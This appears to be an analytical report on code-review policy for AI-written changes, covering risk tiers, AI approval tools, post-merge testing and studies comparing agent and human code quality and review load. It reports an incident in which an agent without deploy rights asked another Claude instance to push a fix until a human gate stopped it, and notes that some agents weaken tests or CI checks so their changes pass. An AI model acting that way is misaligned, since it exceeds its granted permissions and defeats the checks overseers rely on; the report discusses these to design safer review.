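| Medium | ordinary product changes, and sensitive areas such as caching, the automatic updater and system prompts | one |
| High | the riskiest code, and a few cases that always need two people | two |

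A classifier reads each change and assigns its tier. A second classifier can flag the change for review by another person even when the tier requires no reviewer, and changes to some paths always need human review.

In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, the company's deputy security chief, writes that Anthropic reserves human review for "regulated or truly critical code" and that entire codebases have strict human approval. When Claude reviews and merges changes, the company logs each approval with the reasons for it, and people check a sample weighted towards the riskier changes. This check is both lighter and later, because people read only a sample and may read a change only after it has merged.

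Intercom, which makes customer-service software, also approves 19% of its pull requests automatically, according to a company figure Clinton cites. Intercom says its deployments doubled while downtime from breaking changes fell by 35%. In *We don't require human review on most PRs anymore*, a company whose engineers used to sign off every pull request says it worked out two tiers with its auditors, Richey May. Low-risk changes there can merge once an AI reviewer has no remaining objections. An audited company can evidently drop universal human review, at least if it agrees the tiers with its auditors beforehand.

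The Claude Code team also says that between June and September 2026 it more than doubled the number of pull requests it merged, while the share it had to revert fell by more than 40%. Nobody has independently checked these figures, as The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) points out. Users could also have had more trouble even as the share fell. Suppose the team merged 1,000 changes in June and reverted 50. With 2,000 merges in September and a share 40% lower, it would revert 60. The share could also have fallen because agents added many harmless edits. Since the team relies on several layers of automated review, the figures can't isolate the effect of asking fewer people to approve changes.

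Any tiered system also has to sort changes correctly. Sorting by file path is predictable and easy to audit. Code owners files on GitHub already let a team require an owner's approval for chosen files. GitHub's *Required review by specific teams now available in rulesets* (2025) announced a further rule that can require a set number of approvals from named teams. The open-source tool *policy-bot* can loosen review as well as tighten it, by automatically approving a pull request that meets conditions on its files, author or branch. But a path rule applies the same checks to a corrected comment in the payment code as to a new refund formula.

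A classifier that reads the change can tell those two apart, but it can also be wrong. The one-line authentication change looked routine, and if a classifier had labeled it routine, the change would have skipped human review. Teams can limit the damage from such errors by combining the methods. cubic's *Auto approval*, the documentation for a commercial AI reviewer, describes rules that block automatic approval of any pull request that touches sensitive files, regardless of the AI's assessment.

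### Approval by an AI reviewer

In a low tier the platform may still require an approval, which an AI reviewer can now give. GitHub had earlier described the pull request as a social contract under which nothing ships until a person is willing to own it. When Anthropic released its Code Review tool in March 2026, it said the tool would not approve pull requests because "that's still a human call", according to ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’*. By the end of November both companies were offering AI approval.

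Copilot now ends every review by assessing whether the pull request is ready to approve, but the assessment alone doesn't affect merging. According to GitHub, a company's administrators can forbid Copilot from approving any pull requests or let each organisation (a group of repositories) decide, and an organisation can leave the choice to each repository. Copilot's approvals can also be limited to certain file paths, so a cautious team could allow them only for the documentation folder and keep human approval for everything else.

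Anthropic's Claude Ship, launched in November 2026, covers more of the process. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) describes its three parts. Code Review looks for faults. PR Steward fixes failing CI checks, merge conflicts and problems that reviewers raise, and after each push it posts a comment explaining how to undo its changes. PR Steward can't approve or merge changes. Claude Approvals approves changes under a policy that the team writes in plain language and stores in the repository. PR Steward and Claude Approvals are both in beta.

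If the policy allows it and GitHub's automatic merging is on, a pull request can be merged without human involvement. GitHub's branch rules still apply, so a team can require human approval on any branch. Anthropic recommends that most customers start in observe-only mode, in which Claude reports what it would have approved, and warns that Ship "may miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues".

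Two settings need particular care. The first is whether the author of a change counts towards the human approvals required by policy, which organisations can choose, according to Spargo (2026) in *Anthropic launches Claude Ship to let AI agents approve code*. If the author does count, Maya could ask an agent for a change, provide the one required human approval herself and leave the rest to Claude. GitHub's rule for its own agent prevents this by not counting the requester's approval. The second is the plain approval count, which a team may have set years ago assuming that approvers were people. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop*, part of a course for developers, tells teams to require a code owner's approval through branch protection. If the owners are all people, an AI's approval can't replace theirs.

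It is hard to judge from outside how good the AI reviewer is. Clinton reports that Anthropic's automated reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents. Those bugs had passed the checks in place at the time, so the reviews add something, but they would still have missed about two-thirds. This is much stronger evidence for adding an AI reviewer than for removing a human one. An AI reviewer may also miss the same kinds of errors as the AI that wrote the code. Anthropic runs several narrow reviewers with separate context and says they don't share biases, though Clinton gives no measurements of this.

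One incident at Anthropic is a good argument for keeping human review at some gates. The company's agent for investigating faults in live systems can read logs, write documents and post in company channels, but it can't deploy a fix. After a model upgrade, it sent a Slack message asking another Claude instance, one that could write code, to push the fix. A human review gate stopped the attempt. Clinton concludes that a company has to count an agent's access to other agents as part of that agent's permissions. The same reasoning applies to AI approval, since an agent that can get another agent's approval in practice has a way to merge.

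### Testing after the merge

A team can also keep its checks but run more of them later. Anthropic moved in this direction because of volume, which it says rose from about 2,500 merged changes a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. Git normally gives every copy of a repository the complete history, which for Anthropic's main branch is almost 100 gigabytes, and the company's CI jobs check out code about 25 million times a day. So a team of seven built a replacement, Scion, which keeps the history on servers and sends each job only the files it needs.

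Faster checkouts did not fix the merge queue, which tests each change on top of the ones ahead of it. Spread over 24 hours, 30,000 merges come to about 21 a minute. If a test run takes half an hour, more than 600 other changes are ready to merge before it finishes. Anthropic's own estimate, according to the French translation of its post in *Anthropic remplace Git par son système interne Scion*, is that hundreds or even thousands of changes merge during a test run. Anthropic therefore focused on automated tests that run after the merge and before deployment. According to @IT's summary of the post, Claude quickly fixes the conflicts that result.

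Anthropic's Claude Code team still blocks merges until the required CI checks pass, and it repeats those checks in a merge queue. Anthropic therefore does not use lighter or later checks for all of its code.

The company's remark about reviewing intent is also only about the engineers who built Scion. According to the post quoted in the newsletter Second Thoughts, they "still review every change request", but they examine the intent of a change instead of reading every line. They ask whether the change should exist and whether it fits the design. They often had to tell Claude "no", because agents would sometimes break a core constraint of the system to satisfy a pattern that nobody should have allowed. A test would not necessarily catch that. But these engineers had designed the system themselves, and reviewing intent is much harder for someone who doesn't know what the code is supposed to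 look like. Engineers who review only intent also rely on tests to catch off-by-one errors.

### A broken main branch, rollback and records

A test failure before the merge normally affects only the author, whose change waits until somebody fixes it. If tests run after the merge, the faulty change is already on main when they fail, and everyone who starts new work from main gets the fault too. An agent that starts from a broken copy may waste effort on a failure it did not cause, or "repair" it in a way that conflicts with the real fix.

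Steve Yegge, a veteran programmer, has tried an extreme version of later checking. He runs about forty agents on an online game, and they produce roughly 175 commits a day. His build takes half an hour, so a queue that tested one commit at a time could handle only 48 a day. He first tested commits in batches of ten, but his queue still grew to 166. He then began putting 120 to 150 commits onto main at once and having agents fix whatever broke.

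The chance that a batch passes falls quickly as the batch grows. If 2% of commits are faulty (an invented rate), a batch of ten passes about 82% of the time, but a batch of 150 passes only about 5%. Yegge should expect a batch of that size to break main almost every time, and he accepts this.

In *Steve Yegge Deleted the Wrong Thing*, Danjou agrees with the arithmetic but objects to the conclusion. When a check fails before the merge, the failure can be traced to one change, and the agent that wrote it still has its goal and plan. After the merge, the agents have finished, and others must work out what 150 changes were meant to do. Danjou would keep the gate before the merge and make the queue faster and more parallel. He sells merge queues and tells readers to discount his view accordingly. Still, the problem he describes is real, and a team can reduce it by storing each agent's task and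 reasoning with its commit.

Checking changes after the merge also makes rollback harder. A team can reject a bad change before the merge without affecting anything else, but once it is merged, other changes may depend on it. Suppose an agent renames a function at ten o'clock and the team discovers at eleven that the change also broke invoicing. By then 200 merged changes may use the new name, and reverting the rename would break them all. The team has to write a fix or revert only the part that affects invoices. In the meantime, it must be able to deploy an older version of main that passed its tests.

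Testing after the merge protects users only if there is a gap between merging and deployment. Many teams deploy automatically from main, and some apply infrastructure settings the moment they merge, so tests after the merge would check changes already in production. These teams would have to keep testing before the merge unless they added a separate gate before deployment.

Running checks later also changes where the evidence for them is kept. A pull request normally holds the test results and approval for one revision, so an auditor can read both in one place. If the decisive tests run later on a batch, the team has to record which changes were in the batch, which tests ran on it and which deployment used it, and link all of this to the original approvals. Even finding out who last edited a given line can take extra work. Scion's basic record of a change contains only the changed files,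 and Mynavi News' *AIによるコード生成急増でGitが限界に* (2026) explains that Anthropic had to build additional data structures to identify a line's last editor. The company also sends every automated approval and every message between agents to its security log so that people can trace decisions afterwards.

### Firms without Anthropic's tools

Few companies could copy this arrangement, and Anthropic agrees. A company that adopted Scion would have to move code review, code search and CI to new systems as well. According to Mynavi News, Anthropic also says it spends more on tokens (the units of text that models process) than other companies realistically could. It does not plan to sell Scion and would rather share the design with GitHub, GitLab and open-source developers.

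Price also matters for the smaller tools. In March, Anthropic expected its AI reviewer to cost $15 to $25 per pull request. At that rate, a team that opens fifty pull requests a day would pay $750 to $1,250 a day, not counting any savings in reviewers' time. Teams can now choose a quicker review and set a monthly limit, but a quicker review is weaker justification for removing human approval.

Most companies don't have Anthropic's problem yet, either. GitLab's *Scaling Git for the agentic software factory* (2026) reports that its customers pushed code 50% more often than a year earlier and created 40% more CI runs. GitLab sells a remedy for this growth, so it has no reason to understate it, but the growth is still far smaller than Anthropic's twelvefold rise in four months. Anthropic expects other companies to meet similar limits within six to twelve months. Until they do, a team whose volume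 has grown by half can usually buy more test machines and keep testing before the merge. Such a team is short of reviewers' time, and it can save some of that with risk tiers without changing its version control.

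## Whether AI-generated changes carry more risk than human ones

Supporters of equal checks and supporters of stricter checks for AI-generated code first disagree about whether an AI-written change is riskier than a human-written change of the same size that does the same kind of job.

Published evidence suggests that knowing whether an AI or a person wrote a change helps little in judging its risk. Studies mostly find small differences in quality between AI and human changes, or none, and on several measures agents differ more from one another than from people. These findings support equal checks less strongly than they seem to, because the measures are crude and most comparisons of bugs and reverts leave out changes that reviewers rejected.

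### What researchers count

Researchers cannot directly observe harm across thousands of repositories, so they count events that GitHub records or code patterns that a program can detect.

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Merge rate | pull requests that maintainers merge | why they refused the others, and faults in those they merged |
| Failed checks | tests and scans that fail on a change | faults that no test covers, and tests that the change itself weakened |
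| Revert rate | merged changes that somebody later undoes | faults that somebody repairs with a new change |
| Bug-inducing changes | merged changes whose lines a later bug fix alters | bugs that nobody has found yet |
| Security findings | risky patterns that a scanner recognises | faults that depend on context, such as a missing permission check |
| Duplicated code | new functions that resemble existing ones | whether the copy ever causes a fault |

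Some of these measures also count things that aren't faults. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) does not use reverts as a main outcome, since a team may undo a change because it has redesigned a feature.

### Merges and failed checks

Much of this research uses AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests by five agents: OpenAI's Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. The most-used subset has 33,596 pull requests from repositories with more than 100 GitHub stars. Codex wrote about 65% of them, so any average for agents as a group mostly reflects Codex.

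*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) found that maintainers had merged 71% of these pull requests. The rate was highest for documentation (84%), CI (79%) and build changes (74%), compared with 64% for bug fixes and 55% for performance improvements. Maintainers were less likely to merge large changes, and each additional failed check was associated with about 15% lower odds of merging. A change that starts with a 71% chance of being merged would have about a 68% chance after one failed check and 61% after three.

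This analysis of the dataset covers only agent pull requests, so it shows which agent changes maintainers accept but not whether they would have accepted more from people. Rejection is also a poor sign of a defect. Ehsani and colleagues read a sample of 600 rejected pull requests and found that 228 had received no meaningful human response. Another 142 duplicated work in other pull requests. Builds or tests had failed in 99 cases, and the code was wrong or incomplete in 34.

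Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, found much the same among bug fixes. They examined 326 agent fixes that maintainers had closed without merging. Another pull request had already solved the problem in 22% of cases, while 18% failed tests and 15% were incorrect or incomplete. Including build and deployment failures, about 39% had a technical fault. Maintainers closed 26% of all the agents' bug fixes unmerged, so only about one in ten of all the fixes failed for a technical reason that the researchers could identify.

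In Nachuma and Zibran's analysis, merging correlated most strongly with whether a pull request had received any review. Once they accounted for this, adding tests made no clear difference. They suggest that reviewers spend their time on changes that already look promising. If so, review is partly a result of quality and partly a cause of acceptance.

### Agents' changes to the checks themselves

The 79% figure for CI changes is the important one for anyone designing gates, because these changes edit the files that control which tests run and when. The damage from a bad feature usually stays within that feature, but if a maintainer merges an edit that skips a security scan on some pull requests, every later change goes through a weaker gate, including changes people write by hand.

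Maintainers merged CI changes at a higher rate than new features for all four agents that had submitted more than a handful of CI changes. The rates were 86% against 81% for Codex, 63% against 38% for Copilot, 61% against 54% for Devin and 94% against 60% for Cursor, though Cursor had only 16 CI changes. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026), a study of popular Python repositories, also found consistently high merge rates for changes to workflows and builds. The paper suggests that such changes are small and easy for automated tools to verify. That is reassuring when a change corrects a file name, but much less so when it alters the tool that would verify it.

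These figures don't show that agents often weaken checks. CI changes made up only about 1% of the dataset, and Ehsani and colleagues did not separate changes that tightened a check from those that loosened one. But GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* says some agents do weaken checks so that their changes pass. It tells reviewers to read changes to workflows, test settings and build scripts before any application code, and to block any weakening that has no explicit justification.

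Weakened checks would also distort the research, because an agent that deletes a failing test lowers its count of failed checks and probably raises its chance of a merge.

### Bugs and reverts after the merge

In July 2026, Mazloomzadeh and colleagues also published one of the most direct comparisons of bugs in agent and human changes. They compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with 2,275 merged human ones, balanced by repository and period. To find bugs, they used a method called SZZ, which searches for commits whose messages contain words such as "fix" or "crash". For each one, it finds the earlier commit that last changed the same lines and treats that commit as the source of the bug.

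The study divided the time each repository had used agents into four equal periods. In every period, a smaller share of agent changes than of human changes introduced a bug. The difference was statistically significant only in the last period (p = 0.021), and even then it was very small.

The researchers did not match the two groups on size of change or type of task. Size probably doesn't explain the result, because the groups changed similar numbers of lines overall, but the type of task might. The agents' most common tasks were documentation, dependency updates and tests, and a documentation change is very unlikely to introduce a bug. Agents doing that mix of work should have had a lower bug rate than people even if their code was no better.

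SZZ is also inaccurate. In an earlier evaluation, the version used in the study found 67% of known bug-inducing commits, but only 39% of the commits it flagged had introduced bugs. Errors like these hide real differences. Suppose that 10% of human changes and 15% of agent changes really introduce bugs. If the method makes the same kinds of error on both groups, it would flag about 20% and 23%. Each period provided roughly a quarter of the sample, and a test on that much data would usually miss the gap. The study is therefore fair evidence against a large excess of bugs in merged agent changes, but it provides little evidence about a moderate one.

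Studies of reverts differ by agent. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed merged changes for 90 days and reported these rates:

| Author | Share reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|
| People | 11.5% |
| Codex | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% |
| Copilot | 12.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% |

Only the rates for Codex and Devin differed significantly from the human rate. The pooled rate for all five agents is about 7.7%, well below the human rate. Without Codex, the pooled rate is about 13.0%, above the human rate, so whether agents do better or worse than people here depends on whether the sample includes Codex.

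The Codex revert rate is less impressive than it looks. Kraishan took the human changes from 810 repositories that also contained agent changes. These repositories had only 9,750 agent pull requests, but the Codex rate alone covers 17,756, so many of the Codex changes must come from projects with no human changes in the comparison. Kraishan also identified reverts from the messages of later commits to the file that each change had edited most, so a change to a frequently edited file could be counted as reverted even if nobody had undone it.

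In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, a census of 180 million repositories, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) also found that results differed between agents. Developers reverted Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human commits, but reverted commits by OpenHands, an open-source agent, 34% more often. Claude Code's revert rate was only 1.1%, about a tenth of Kraishan's figure, so the rate depends heavily on whether researchers count commits or pull requests and on how they identify reverts. For all three agents in this part of the census, commits came just before a bug fix to the same file less often than chance would predict.

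*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month at one company, controlling for size. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix within a week of an AI-labelled change than after other changes. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they were probably just busier.

### Infrastructure code

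Teams also use code to set up servers, networks and access permissions, and a mistake in that code can expose or delete a database. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, studied 349,156 pull requests involving such code, opened between January 2025 and May 2026. Unlike most other researchers, they distinguished "disclosed" agents from "silent" ones. An agent was disclosed if its own account opened the pull request or the description named it. It was silent if the pull request looked like a developer's, or occasionally a bot's, but a commit inside it carried a trace of the agent, such as a co-author line.

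| Author | Pull requests | Merge rate | Difference from people within the same repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 199,343 | 78.9% | |
| Undisclosed agents | 27,842 | 87.4% | 4.0 points lower |
| Disclosed agents | 10,779 | 76.3% | 10.4 points lower |
| Maintenance bots | 111,192 | 51.8% | 29.9 points lower |

The last column also adjusts for size, tool and month. Undisclosed agents had the highest merge rate overall, but maintainers merged their changes less often than people's in Barrak and colleagues' like-for-like comparison. The overall rate was higher because developers used these agents in repositories where maintainers also merged more of people's changes (86.2%, compared with 75.6% elsewhere). The rate for bots was low mostly because newer updates had replaced about 70% of the bot changes that maintainers refused.

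Maintainers merged fewer changes from disclosed agents, and the kind of change did not explain the difference. They may have examined changes more closely when they could see that an agent had written them, or developers may have supervised those agents less. Either explanation fits Copilot's record, in which maintainers merged 86.6% of changes submitted by a developer and 70.3% of those submitted by the agent. But developers can also discard bad attempts before submitting, which could raise their merge rate.

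The researchers paired 2,645 agent changes with human changes made in the same repository within 90 days of them. All the changes edited Amazon cloud settings written for Terraform, a widely used infrastructure tool. The researchers looked for six patterns that may waste resources or make a system harder to manage, such as oversized machines or a missing shared record of what Terraform has built. Agents introduced at least one pattern in 10.4% of their changes, and people did so in 10.3%. Allowing for chance, the agents' odds could have been from 17% lower to 25% higher than people's.

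The kind of change mattered far more than the author. Agents introduced one of these patterns in 39.4% of their changes that created new infrastructure, and people did so in 39.8% of theirs. For changes to existing settings, the rate was below 3% for both. A check aimed at new infrastructure would catch many more of these problems than one aimed at agents.

These patterns are not security holes or outages, and agents may still differ from people on more dangerous edits. Undisclosed agents broadened access permissions in an estimated 14.2% of changes, compared with 9.8% for people, but the estimates were too uncertain to establish a difference.

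### Security findings and duplicated code

Kraishan also scanned the lines that each change added in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. The scanner found at least one risky pattern in 2.9% of agent changes and 4.6% of human changes. Agents wrote passwords or keys directly into the code less often than people did (0.9% against 2.2%). Claude Code was the exception, with findings in 9.5% of its changes. Its typical change had 495 lines, compared with 52 for people, so the scanner had much more code to check, but Claude Code also had slightly more findings per line than people did.

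This supports the view that agents avoid some well-known mistakes, but it doesn't show that their code is more secure. A scanner of this type matches text, so it would not detect a billing page that fails to check who is requesting an invoice.

A September 2026 benchmark, *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, also found that the answer depends on the model. In Python, an automated analyser reported more defects in human-written samples than in those from ChatGPT or DeepSeek-Coder, but fewer than in those from Qwen2.5-Coder. The types of defect differed too, and more than half of those in the human code concerned interfaces, the points where parts of a program meet. A team might therefore need different tests for agents' code, but not necessarily more tests.

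Agents look worst on duplicated code. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for new functions that do the same job as existing ones but are written differently, which ordinary tools miss. They used a model to turn each function into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar each new function was to the existing ones. Each pull request received the score of its closest match. The average was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people. Conventional measures, such as lines added and code complexity, were nearly the same for both.

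Duplicated code causes trouble after the merge, when a developer fixes a bug in one copy without knowing about the other. Neither a 90-day revert count nor a passing test is likely to reveal this.

The scores come from 617 pull requests in one repository, crewAI, because calculating them took a lot of computation. Because the score uses the closest match, a change that adds many functions is also more likely to score high, and Huang and colleagues did not report scores for changes of equal size. GitHub cites the paper as finding that agent code brings more technical debt (extra work a team will have to do later) per change. That is a reasonable concern, but the researchers measured similarity between functions and did not track later maintenance.

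They also found that reviewers' comments on agent changes showed less anger and disgust, and more neutrality, joy and sadness. They suspect that tidy code makes reviewers less vigilant. The comments are consistent with this, but reviewers may simply be more polite, or less engaged, when their comments can't hurt anyone's feelings.

### How different tasks distort a comparison

Developers choose which tasks to give agents, and this choice alone can make agents look dangerous or safe. Suppose a team's developers make 1,000 changes and its agents make another 1,000. Each change is either a routine update or a new feature. Whoever writes the code, 2% of routine updates and 12% of new features cause a fault.

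| | Routine updates | New features | Total faults | Fault rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 800 changes, 16 faults | 200 changes, 24 faults | 40 | 4% |
| Agents | 200 changes, 4 faults | 800 changes, 96 faults | 100 | 10% |

The agents appear to be two and a half times as risky as people, although they do exactly as well at each task. A rule that doubled the number of reviewers for agents would slow down their 200 safe updates and leave the people's 200 features with one reviewer each. If the team swapped the two workloads, agents would look safer than people, again only because of the tasks they were assigned.

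The mix of work given to AI varies between settings. Disclosed agents in the infrastructure study created new infrastructure in 34.0% of their changes, compared with 21.4% for people, so they did more of the work that most often introduced wasteful patterns. By contrast, *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that developers mostly used AI for small, local edits and used it less often in the 30 days before a release. Researchers can adjust for the type and size of a change, but it is much harder to adjust for a developer's private sense that a job is too delicate to give to AI.

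### Other biases in the comparisons

Most figures on bugs and reverts cover only merged changes. Suppose people and agents each propose 1,000 changes, and 50 of the people's and 150 of the agents' have serious bugs. If reviewers catch 80% of the agents' buggy changes but only 40% of the people's, 30 from each group get merged. A researcher looking only at merged changes would find almost no difference, even though three times as many of the agents' proposals had serious bugs. If the team therefore reviewed agents' changes no more carefully than people's, 90 of the agents' buggy changes would get merged.

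These numbers are invented, but maintainers do filter changes before merging them. In the Python repositories that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues studied, maintainers merged about 77% of agents' closed pull requests and about 85% of people's. Equal results after the merge therefore reflect both the agents' work and the reviewers' filtering, and they support keeping at least the review that produced them.

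Undisclosed AI work can make agents and people look more alike than they are, whichever is better. In the infrastructure study, about one in eight of the pull requests that looked human, excluding bots, contained traces of an agent, and others may have involved an agent that left none. If AI wrote 30% of the changes in a "human" group, and those changes were as faulty as those labelled as AI-written, a true gap of five percentage points in fault rates would appear as 3.5.

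Ehsani, Alam, Nachuma, Kraishan, Mazloomzadeh and Huang, with their colleagues, also all drew on the same source, AIDev, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six separate samples would be.

The agents they studied are also old. The changes Kraishan examined date from December 2024 to July 2025, and Mazloomzadeh and colleagues stopped collecting data in November 2025. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes on the same task, but developers may trust them with harder tasks, so the rate of faults in real projects could rise or fall. A team that bases a permanent rule on 2025 figures, whether strict or lenient, would be guessing whether the rule suits its current tools.

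### What would settle the question

Random assignment would remove the problem of task choice. A large company could take several thousand well-described jobs, group them by type, expected size and possible damage, and randomly assign the jobs within each group to a person, an agent, or a person working with an AI assistant. The third option would be included because much of today's code is written that way. The agent versions should be the ones the company uses.

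The researchers would have to record every proposal, even those reviewers reject, and run hidden tests on each. Comparing all proposals would show how good the authors are, and comparing only the merged ones would show how well the authors and the gate work together. The researchers would then follow the merged changes for a year. Assessors who don't know who wrote the code would trace each incident to its cause and grade the harm, so that a misspelt heading doesn't count as much as a leak of customer data.

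Hiding the author from reviewers would be harder. Kraishan found that Copilot and Claude Code typically write comments on 6% to 8% of the lines they add, while the typical human change has none. Applying the same formatting step to every change could remove some of these clues, but removing useful comments would change the code under test.

The study would have to be large. The researchers would need about 3,800 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between fault rates of 10% and 12% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference between 1% and 1.5% would take about 7,700 in each group. To claim that agents and people are equally safe, the researchers would also have to decide beforehand how large a difference to ignore.

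Even a clear difference in risk between AI-generated and human changes wouldn't show that stricter review helps, because a second reviewer may miss the same bugs as the first. The company should therefore also randomly assign changes from each group to one or two reviewers, then compare the harm prevented with the extra reviewers' hours. A team deciding on its rules needs this comparison more than the one between AI and human changes, and could run this part of the experiment without reassigning anyone's work.

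## Whether review can keep pace with AI-generated changes

A rule that requires one human approval doesn't set a minimum time for reading the change. Suppose five reviewers each have six hours a week for review, or 30 hours in all. If the team opens 60 changes a week, they can spend an average of 30 minutes on each. If agents raise the number to 240, the average falls to 7.5 minutes.

To keep giving each change 30 minutes, the team would need 120 hours of review a week. It would have to add fifteen reviewers or have the current five each review for 24 hours a week. Otherwise, the team can read 60 changes properly and approve the other 180 unread, skim all of them, or let the queue grow. Most teams will probably not hire that many people, and will instead skim more changes and approve more without reading them.

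*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company, conducted in July and August 2026. The typical respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review, so six hours is a realistic weekly allowance. Among those who could compare their work with the time before AI-assisted coding, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder and 22% said it had become easier. About a third of all respondents said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted. One interviewee said of impatient code authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

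Many changes have also become harder to read. Sixty percent of respondents said oversized changes had become more common, while 13% said they had become less common. Nearly half said authors were now more often unable to explain or justify a change. A reviewer who now has 7.5 minutes instead of 30 may therefore also have a harder change to review. However, more respondents said that descriptions lacking necessary context had become rarer than said they had become more common.

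These are opinions from one company, and only about 9% of invited developers took part. Overloaded reviewers may have been more eager than others to respond, or may have had less time to do so.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, the single-company study cited earlier for its comparison of follow-up bug fixes, has the most detailed record of review under this kind of load. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company gave outside researchers its records on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

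The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers opened an average of 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* reports how review changed:

| Share of pull requests with | Before the surge | At the end of the study |
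|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| only silent approval from people | about 50% | about 50% |
| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

A silent approval, one without a written comment, doesn't prove that nobody read the change, since a careful reviewer may have nothing to add to a ten-line fix. Half of the company's pull requests already had only silent approvals before the surge, and that share held steady. But the median reviewer's silent approvals roughly doubled, while their commented reviews stayed at about three a month.

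For every 100 pull requests the company had in early 2025, it had about 310 by April 2026. The number that got a human review with comments rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. On these figures, reviewers did no less detailed review than before, but their capacity for it was roughly fixed, and the extra changes got silent approvals, AI reviews or both.

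In the study's like-for-like comparison, changes with the company's AI label were as likely as others to get a human review. After the company set its target, the labelled changes received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge once a person had started reviewing them.

By the end, about 90% of the company's pull requests had the AI label. Requiring a second reviewer for AI-generated changes would have nearly doubled the number of human reviews needed, when a third of the company's changes were getting none. A team can keep up with a stricter rule for AI-generated changes while AI writes a small part of the code, but once AI writes most of it, the team needs some other way to decide which changes people should review.

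A manager who tracked only merge times could have missed that the company sped up mainly by sending a smaller share of its changes through detailed human review. During 2025, the slowest tenth of pull requests came to take more than about 66 hours from first commit to merge or close, but that figure fell in 2026. Among pull requests with a commented human review, the slowest tenth still took more than about 73 hours, compared with 63 before the surge.

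This company did not limit spending on AI tools, and many of its repositories were new. The volume of AI-generated changes may grow more slowly elsewhere, which would give teams more time to adjust.

### Two explanations for flat reverts

The share of the company's pull requests that reverted earlier changes fell slightly. It should have risen if less review had let many more serious faults through.

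People who favour lighter checks can take this as a sign that the lost review was unnecessary. Automated reviewers had taken over part of the work, and human comments may never have prevented many reverts. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which most of the issues that reviewers raised concerned maintainability, meaning how easy the code is to understand and change later. Problems of this kind, such as a confusing function name, rarely lead to a revert.

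The same finding also suggests why the harm might not be visible yet. If the missing comments would have been about structure and naming, the revert rate would stay flat while the code slowly became harder to work with. The company's AI-labelled changes rose most steeply after November 2025, so many were less than six months old when the data ended, and a security hole can go unnoticed for much longer.

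A revert also depends on somebody noticing the fault, tracing it to one change and deciding that undoing the change is easier than patching it. A developer who never read the change is less likely to notice the fault or trace it. The revert rate may therefore have stayed flat because the company became worse at finding faults just as it began to let more of them through.

Even a real increase in the revert rate could be too small to see. Suppose a company reverts 20 of every 1,000 merged changes, and its commented reviews stop another four that it would have had to revert. If it halves the number of those reviews, two of the four get through, and the rate rises from 2.0% to 2.2%. A few hundred easy documentation changes would hide that increase. As with the Claude Code team's revert figures, the total number of reverts can also rise while their share of changes stays flat or falls. The researchers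 estimated that each developer's reverts at the company in the study rose by a factor of about 1.4, while their pull requests rose by a factor of 1.8.

Yang and colleagues also cite a study that linked greater participation in review to fewer defects after release. This gives some reason to think that review matters, though well-run projects may simply have both more review and fewer defects. The company's flat revert rate is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it can't show whether the missing reviews would have prevented rarer or slower harm.

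### Open-source AI projects

Open-source developers show a similar pattern, which suggests that the company's own habits may not fully explain its results. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined more than 2,000 GitHub repositories for AI software, comparing early 2024, before coding agents were common, with three quarters ending in June 2026. By the end, the typical regular contributor was submitting 183% more code.

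People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests from ordinary accounts with no trace of AI, the same as in early 2024. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted contributors equally. A manager who tracked only whether a review took place would therefore have seen little change.

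However, by June 2026 the number of human comments per 1,000 lines had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level on pull requests with traces of AI, and to 46% on the others. If reviewers write the same number of comments while the amount of code grows by 183%, the rate per line falls to 35% of what it was. These projects therefore seem to fit the pattern at the company, where people kept doing about the same amount of detailed review as the amount of code grew.

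Comments per line may fall even if reviewers read just as carefully. AI tools may write longer code for the same job, and an automated reviewer may already have caught the minor problems. Bodkin and colleagues call the decline "suggestive of reduced attention", which seems about right.

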